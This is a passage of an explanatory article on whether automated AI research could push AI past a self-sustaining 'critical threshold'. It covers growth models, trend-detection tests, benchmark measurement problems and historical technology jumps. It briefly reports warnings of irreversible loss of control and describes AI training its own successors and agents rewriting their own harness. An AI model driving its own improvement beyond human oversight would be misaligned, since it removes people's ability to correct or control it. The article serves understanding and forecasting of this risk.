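# Whether Autonomous Learning and Generative Models Are Pushing AI Toward a Critical Capability Threshold

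## What a critical capability threshold would be

A capability threshold in artificial intelligence (AI) is a point at which the way AI abilities grow changes in kind. AI has improved quickly for more than a decade, but fast improvement alone does not cross such a threshold. The usual proposed cause is the use of AI to build better AI, since each improvement might then speed up the next. Some researchers think this will soon produce a break with past progress, while others expect the current fast trend to continue or slow.

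Until recently the question was mostly theoretical. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress past the threshold would be too fast for ordinary lawmaking, and urged governments to prepare now. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. If they are right, rules written after the threshold is crossed will come too late,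 though governments have more time if no threshold exists.

### Four meanings of the word

People use "threshold" for at least four different things:

1. A sudden rise in a measured ability as models grow. Small models do no better than chance at some task and larger ones do much better, which researchers call an emergent ability.
2. An abrupt change during one training run. A single model goes, within a short stretch of its training, from failing at something to doing it.
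3. The point at which AI-driven improvement sustains itself. Beyond it, progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay as they are.
4. A line that a company or government draws in advance. When a model's test results reach the line, stronger safeguards come into force.

In most current debate, the "critical" threshold is the point at which improvement sustains itself. A nuclear reactor goes critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more to split, though the atoms themselves have not changed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to AI development, using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. AI crosses the threshold when that number passes 1, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence". Economists call this self-sustaining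 acceleration, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse in terms of the strength of the feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less.

A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing the threshold. Every ability might improve smoothly, and the feedback might strengthen with them until it passed the critical value. A model might also jump well ahead of its predecessor, after which progress returned to its old pace. A jump would matter most in an ability that AI research needs and AI systems still lack. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* names "research taste" as a candidate, meaning skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to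 trust. This is still largely a human skill, but the company suggests that it may be one more thing that AI systems fail at for a time and then get good at. If it arrived all at once, the feedback could pass the critical value between one model and the next.

Abrupt changes within a training run matter mainly because they can shorten the warning developers get. A developer who tests a model only occasionally may find that a new ability is already there.

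Safeguard lines differ because people choose where to put them. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's own safety rules, and OpenAI restricted the model to higher-security research environments. "Critical" here is a grade of danger in one field, and the rule would work just as well if AI progress were slowing down. People could also draw a line for self-improvement itself. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

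"Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, is the most common and most troublesome term in this debate. Everyone uses it to mean some feedback from what AI can do to how AI improves. Two researchers at the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) point out that some writers apply it to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that improves itself without human involvement. In mid-2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI while Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet", but these statements need not conflict, since the term has several meanings. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

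### How present systems learn

The systems at issue are generative models, which are trained to produce text, code, images or other data like the data they learned from. They include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the real one slightly more likely. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue a legal contract or a computer program, although nobody has written rules of law or programming into it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed".

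Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), it has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade for the largest training runs. At that rate it multiplies about a thousandfold in five years, and the early years look flat on an ordinary graph. Researchers therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) and growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. On an ordinary graph, the same growth curves sharply upwards, so a threshold is easier to look for on a logarithmic one, where an upward bend means that the growth rate itself has risen.

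Pretraining teaches a model to imitate, while reinforcement learning trains it on the results of its own attempts. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy of itself, so practice gets harder as the model improves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way from little more than the rules. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check that an answer is correct, such as a test suite for computer code or a proof checker for mathematics. Self-play and training on verifiable rewards are forms of autonomous learning, in which a system produces its own practice, data or tasks and improves from the results with little human labelling. Chan and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of practice. It also reduces the need for internet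 text, whose supply they expect to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028.

A model that only answers questions cannot do research. Research requires an AI agent, which acts, observes the effect, and adjusts what it does next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools for it, and feeds the results back.

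Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and measures how often the model's fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic notes that scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. With scores that high, the benchmark can no longer measure progress, even if models keep improving.

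### How the pieces could form a loop

Suppose a company wants to make training cheaper. A model pretrained on many papers and programs can propose fifty changes to the training code, most of them useless. An agent tries each one on a small model and measures the result. The results show which change works, and they can also serve as a reward that trains the model to make better proposals. The company then uses the successful change to train the next model, so the next round starts with a model that is more capable or cost less to train.

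General knowledge, practice against a check, and discovery all contribute to this, and none of them would achieve much alone. If none of the fifty proposals works, there is nothing to reward, and without a check, there is no way to tell which one works. Most discoveries also do not help to improve AI itself. A faster method of multiplying matrices lowers the cost of the next model, because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, but an AI-made proof about the equations of fluid flow does not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists such a method, found with AI in 2022, along with AI-written code and AI-run experiments, as minor examples of AI already contributing to its own development.

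The loop would run fastest through software. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth in AI's resources to better hardware (about 1.5 times a year), more spending on it (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), which together come to roughly tenfold a year. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, but better chips require manufacturing and construction that take years. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on the case in which software advances alone drive the acceleration.

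They also list factors that could slow progress. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation and delay all the others, and a large training run can take three months or more, however capable the researchers or AI systems are. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, pointed to another obstacle, telling Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". People still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve and judge whether the result is any good. Pachocki, who is far more optimistic about the pace, also concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to score, and research taste is among the hardest to score.

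### From Good to the present debate

The idea of such a loop goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good concluded that such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

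The argument does not fully establish its conclusion, because the definition implies only one better machine. An explosion requires that machine to design another, and so on, a repetition that Ord describes as implicit in Good's reasoning. The successive gains must also not shrink too fast or take longer and longer to achieve, which no definition can guarantee. Much of the later theory concerns when the gains meet these conditions.

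In another respect, Good asked for more than the argument needs, because the machine had to beat people at everything. AI that did most of the work of AI research might be able to build better AI, which could then do the same, even if it remained bad at plumbing or diplomacy. Good also thought that building the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. Today's developers have instead built their systems without fully understanding either the human mind or how the systems work.

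Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the vocabulary from 1965 onwards and finds that writers never reused most of the terms after coining them. Good's "intelligence explosion" is among the few that lasted, along with "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement". A separate argument about sudden change began in 2022, when researchers reported emergent abilities in large language models. Others soon asked whether the jumps came from the models or from how they were scored.

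In 2026 the AI companies took up the older argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Anthropic published its essay in June. In September Pachocki wrote of a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement.

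### The main positions

Chan and colleagues argue that AI's contribution to its own development has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and full self-improvement plausible, but thinks the most likely outcome lies between them, with AI doing most of the development work and people still setting its direction.

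Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The METR note, which two of the same economists wrote, adds that an acceleration might die out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but doesn't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that there would be one great step and suggest that a series of large changes may be a more accurate description. They observe that friction usually turns runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows at what point the growth would slow.

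Someone can expect AI to advance gradually and still think it is dangerous. The researcher Paul Christiano has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Sceptics think self-sustaining improvement is a long way off, if it is coming at all. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article of June 2026, argues that it is distant and would probably take several breakthroughs, because writing code on request is very different from running the whole enterprise. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. Other critics look at who is making the prediction. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*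 (Salvaggio, 2026), written in the week that Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, counts the intelligence explosion among the promises of an investment boom. The companies' financial interest is a reason to want outside evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong or insincere. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found in Anthropic's essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

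## How to tell a threshold from a gradual trend

Much of this disagreement is about how to read a graph. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every six months for years, and then new models start to score above that trend. At least four hypotheses could explain the change.

If the trend is steady, nothing has changed and the high scores are luck or noise. After a one-off jump, ability is higher than it would have been but goes back to doubling every six months. After a change of slope, it settles into a faster steady rate, such as doubling every three months. In self-sustaining acceleration, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the first four take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. Any number of doublings at this pace would fit within 30 months. Ability can't become infinite in month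 30, so the pattern has to break before then, but progress could be extremely fast by that point.

The table uses these invented figures and an assumed fourfold jump. It shows ability at various times after the break as a multiple of its level just before the break.

| Hypothesis | Shape on a logarithmic scale | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | One straight line | 2 | 4 | 16 | 23 |
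| One-off jump | A step, then a line parallel to the old one | 8 | 16 | 64 | 91 |
| Change of slope | A straight line that bends once | 4 | 16 | 256 | 512 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | A curve that keeps getting steeper | 2 | 5 | 150 | 1,280 |

After a year, the jump and the change of slope give the same value, so you can't tell them apart from a single reading then. Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest to see early on, because it matches the steady trend at six months and is still far below the jump and the change of slope at a year. It overtakes the change of slope in month 26, when ability is doubling about once a month.

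### A smooth trend that looks like a threshold

A steady trend can also look like a threshold, depending on what people measure. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it. Suppose that the horizon doubles with each new model, rising from 1 hour to 64 over seven models. The horizons form a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an exponential curve on an ordinary one, with no break in either graph.

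Now suppose that a company tests the same models only on tasks that take a person eight hours. METR assumes that success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, whose formula appears in Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. If d is the number of doublings by which a model's horizon exceeds eight hours (negative if it falls short), and the curve has a slope of 1.5 per doubling, then

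success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × d)).

The seven models succeed about 1, 5, 18, 50, 82, 95 and 99% of the time. Most of the rise comes in two steps, from 18% to 50% and then to 82%, and anyone who saw only these results might conclude that AI had suddenly learned to do a day's work. Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers, can also make progress look sudden.

The sudden rise in the success rate may still matter a great deal in practice. A company that has to check every result may gain nothing from a model that succeeds 18% of the time and a lot from one that succeeds 82%. It might therefore change how it works within two model generations, even though the underlying trend did not change.

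*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how gradual progress in aviation led to a sudden jump in the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Aeroplanes gradually flew faster and further from 1903 onwards, but they could not compete with ships for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 a modified bomber managed it, at around four times the average speed of the record-holding liner. The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rockets could plausibly have predicted.

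AI research may have bars like this. If a model had to run experiments unaided for several days before it could replace much human labour, the pace of research could change abruptly even if the model's time horizon rose smoothly. Safety rules also use fixed bars. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a warning is useful even if the trend doesn't change at that point.

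### Six tests

A real break should survive a change of scale or metric. In the example above, the apparent threshold disappears when the company plots time horizons instead of success on eight-hour tasks. But a real break can also go undetected for lack of data. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, looked for breaks by fitting separate trend lines before and after each possible date and comparing them with a single line. One measure, of how efficiently the systems used computing power, showed a break in December 2025. The best candidate for a break in a performance measure from the same tests fell on the same day, but the evidence was too weak to count because a steady trend would produce an apparent break at least that strong about 12% of the time. The second trend may still have bent, since a small sample of models may not reveal a modest change.

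To support a threshold, a curve with a break should also predict later data better than a smooth one. It has more adjustable numbers than a straight line, so it can usually fit past data more closely even if the break is spurious. It is fairer to fit each curve to the earlier data and check it against the later data, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did with eight candidate curves.

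Later measurements have already exceeded one forecast plateau. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025 and found that growth had passed its inflection point that June. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, here a few hours. They fitted it by minimising errors in hours, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR fits its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A second model by Ge and colleagues, with separate S-curves for basic and reasoning abilities, stayed close to METR's forecast until about July 2026 and then flattened. They offered both models as plausible alternatives and called for a check against later data. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new,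 harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The plateau did not come when expected, but a forecaster's past accuracy doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right. Ge and colleagues prove that if overall ability is the product of several S-curves, one for each new technology, it keeps rising until the last one levels off. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate successfully through several technologies and still fail when no new one arrives.

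A break also has to last, because only later results can separate a one-off jump from a change of slope. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test how quickly their method detects an acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress across all models within two to three months. When they simulated no acceleration, it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. An alarm from such a method is therefore little more than a reason to investigate. Some safety thresholds include a waiting period for this or a similar reason. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes one that requires progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Waiting reduces false alarms, but it also uses up time that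 governments or companies may need if the acceleration is real.

If AI in general has changed, the break should appear on independent measures, including tasks that developers have not trained their models to do. Companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming, so a break on those tests may not extend to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

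A constant gap would not change the slope on a logarithmic scale. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is a better reason for doubt, although four months is a short period for estimating a slope. Agreement between measures can also mislead, because benchmarks built from similar tasks may share the same flaw.

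Researchers also need to measure separately what is causing any acceleration. Companies can speed up progress by buying more computing power or hiring more people, which wouldn't show that AI was driving its own improvement. Anthropic's threshold, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, makes this distinction. Progress must be at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, and it must be plausible that automation, as opposed to headcount, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tries to separate these causes from inside a company. This is hard because useful AI earns revenue that pays for more staff and chips. Subtracting the effect of new chips could therefore remove part of AI's contribution, while ignoring it could credit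 AI with progress that investors' money paid for.

Finally, for progress to count as self-sustaining acceleration rather than a change of slope, its rate has to keep rising as ability rises. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The straight line suggests a faster but steady rate.

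A rising growth rate does not prove feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, overall growth moved towards its rate. Even if neither company sped up, the total would accelerate until Anthropic made up most of it. AI progress could speed up in the same way if a fast-improving method gradually replaced a slower one.

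The opposite mistake is to keep updating the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that when progress accelerates continuously, a moving baseline rises too, so even a large cumulative change might never register as a break. Evaluators therefore need to fix the comparison period in advance.

### Whether AI ability has a scale

All these tests are harder to interpret if the graph's y-axis has no clear meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good y-axis for AI ability. Measuring how fast something is improving requires an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A benchmark score is only a count of correct answers, so going from 90% to 95% could take a much larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 50% to 55%.

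More elaborate measures have the same problem, in Lewis's view. ECI converts benchmark scores into points by assuming that the S-shaped curve relating score to ability differs between benchmarks only in position and steepness. A different assumption would give different intervals. Time horizons have a natural unit, but hours of human work may be a poor measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a larger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons.

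Lewis also offers another explanation for the apparent speed-up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress in their benchmark data nearly doubled from April of that year, and METR's time horizons show a similar change. But many new benchmarks appeared around then, and they separated stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than the old ones had. In METR's tests, models were also moving from very short tasks to longer ones, which probably separate them more sharply too. Equal gains in ability would then produce larger measured gains on both, and the two measures would agree because they shared a distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive", but the possibility weakens the case for treating the measures as independent.

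The argument undermines conclusions drawn from the shape of a single curve. If a scale gives only the order of the models, we can stretch or squeeze its axis in any way that preserves that order. This can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, or put a bend in a straight one. We therefore cannot tell from the shape alone which of the four hypotheses is right, and this limitation applies equally to claims that AI is "hitting a wall" and claims that it is accelerating.

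Other conclusions require only the order of scores, such as that one model is better than another at a given test, or that a model has passed a fixed bar. Order is also enough for some comparisons of speed. If one company takes six months to get from the level of model A to the level of model B, and another takes a year, the first made that improvement faster on any scale that keeps the order. This is because the comparison is in months, which are an interval scale.

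Claims about quantities with their own units also hold up, as long as people do not read more into them. The time horizon can double in 3.6 months whether or not "ability" has doubled. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would shift the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that varied with task length could change the slope, and METR may have introduced one by recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks. This possibility has not been tested.

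Computing power also has its own units, so researchers can measure how much of it developers need to reach a fixed score and check whether that amount is falling at an increasing rate. The answer may depend on the score they choose, but they don't have to know whether one gain in ability is twice as large as another. Lewis's objection therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, as long as people define it in terms of research effort and computing power.

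### How often other technologies have jumped

Past technologies give some idea of how often to expect a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts collected cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the gain of 200 units would be worth 100 years at the old rate. Since five years had passed, the jump would count as 95 years.

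AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, ships and superconductors. It found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to more than a century. Many were in patchy or irregular data, where a surprising point is weaker evidence of a break in the trend. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from a well-established trend. One was the atomic bomb, which was thousands of times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight. About 32% of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps.

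The researchers regard that figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The results also depend on which curve they took as the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes this choice as a matter of judgement. Against a linear or exponential trend in ship size, the steamship *Great Eastern*, completed in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of British warships had been following a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a fixed date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

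Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in an image-recognition contest, contained a jump worth even ten years of progress. This is weak evidence that AI will not jump, and the image-recognition comparison had only two years of earlier data. Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that anything already improving quickly needs a very large jump to qualify. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, so METR's time horizon would have to grow about ten-billionfold at once. A jump worth one or two years of recent AI progress would not count, yet it could carry models past a threshold that matters for research.

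The study also suggests that one-off jumps and changes in growth rate often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, progress in high-temperature superconductors rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year after a record-breaking material appeared in 1987. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a sudden jump in AI ability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

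## Models of AI that improves AI

Unlike AI, the technologies in those historical records did little of the research that improved them. Economists have adapted Charles Jones's 1995 growth model to work out when using AI to improve AI would speed up progress. In Jones's model, research produces new technology, but good ideas get harder to find.

### The growth equation

Most versions of the model track software efficiency, S, which is how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches the same results with half the compute, S doubles. Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers", and this one would be a multiplier of 2. Combining it with a second multiplier of 1.5 would cut the compute needed to a third of the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the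 standard of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 over seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

In the model,

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β).

R is research input, which may come from people or AI systems doing the same work. The constant a is the general productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

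When people do all the research, progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Cunningham and colleagues report that this has been true of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought have found the same for software.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Ord credits this step to recent work by Davidson and co-authors. Substituting S for R gives

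growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1. The ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 93 months in total. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. A thousandfold improvement takes just under six years at r = 1.2, ten years at r = 1 and about twenty years at r = 0.8.

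How quickly growth speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most of these models do not allow that. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the series converges after about 15 years instead of eight.

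The constant a affects the speed of progress but not r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a company might therefore advance very quickly without having passed the threshold, or pass it while progress is still slow.

### Why no real process reaches the limit

At r = 1.2, the equation makes software infinitely efficient in month 93. This can't happen, partly because each round of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, while the equation assumes that each improvement feeds back instantly. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds will fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Efficiency could still grow faster than exponentially, but it could not become infinite.

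Capability could reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shortened so quickly that their total length stayed finite. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Before then, factories would have to produce new kinds of chip within hours.

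A minimum generation time could matter early. In the example with r = 1.2, S has grown about a thousandfold by month 70 and is doubling every three months, about as long as a large training run takes now. If every doubling required a new run and nobody could shorten the runs, growth would stop accelerating at that point and continue at a steady four doublings a year. More efficient software may also shorten the runs, but Ord expects that to reach a limit. Some feedback loops are much faster, such as an agent rewriting its own harness in seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and probably soon stop producing gains.

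Efficiency gains also have limits. No rewrite can more than double the speed of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity. Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through four phases: growth at the pace of human research, a rising growth rate, steady growth at machine speed, and a levelling off. Only the second phase is self-sustaining acceleration, but the third could still be dangerous, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

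Ord also points out that S measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. AI researchers could also improve their intelligence, which would make the equation an underestimate. But unlimited cheap labour might not achieve much in areas with no clear way to score the results.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth. If S has been growing at a steady rate, then R^λ × S^(−β) must have stayed constant, so the growth in research input exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. r then equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R, both measured in doublings a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the threshold.

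They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and r depends heavily on the choice of estimate. The table uses their figure for research input throughout and varies only efficiency growth.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
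| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The uncertainty within a single study is large enough that r could be above or below 1. The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and co-authors, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for this estimate. With research input tripling each year, r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

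Research input is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, but outsiders don't know how companies divide their research spending between staff and chips. AI labour counts as research input too, and it may be growing much faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input has therefore been rising much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency has not kept up, r is lower than the older data suggest.

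Chan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that all the data come from a period when companies were rapidly adding compute, and some software improvements work much better at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from buying more chips. The estimates also cover only the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using a trained model.

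Researchers at Epoch AI, whose work Forethought and others have built on, found it possible that r is above 1 but described the evidence as imperfect and mixed. That still seems right. Lermen's model assumes that AI capability grows in proportion to its current level, which gives exponential progress. Lermen presents this assumption as conservative, but it amounts to setting r at exactly 1 in the growth equation. If ideas get harder to find faster than this implies, growth slows.

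### When AI does only part of the research

In the model so far, AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many tasks, where more work on one can't fully make up for too little on another. In this model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

The difference is easiest to see when research needs every task in a fixed proportion. Suppose people still have to do 10% of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly. If all the researchers move to that 10%, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, and more efficient AI won't raise that limit. Cutting the human share to 5% would double the limit, just as cutting it from 100% to 50% would. Steady progress in automation could therefore have little visible effect for years and then a very large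 one.

Researchers disagree about whether the human share can approach zero. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and they release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much better off their users are. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving AI and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast take-off.

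AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them practically free, efficiency doubles and then stops improving until somebody makes progress on the other. They call this a growth spurt. It would look like self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted, and they expect the largest spurts where results are easy to check.

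### Whether compute would hold research back

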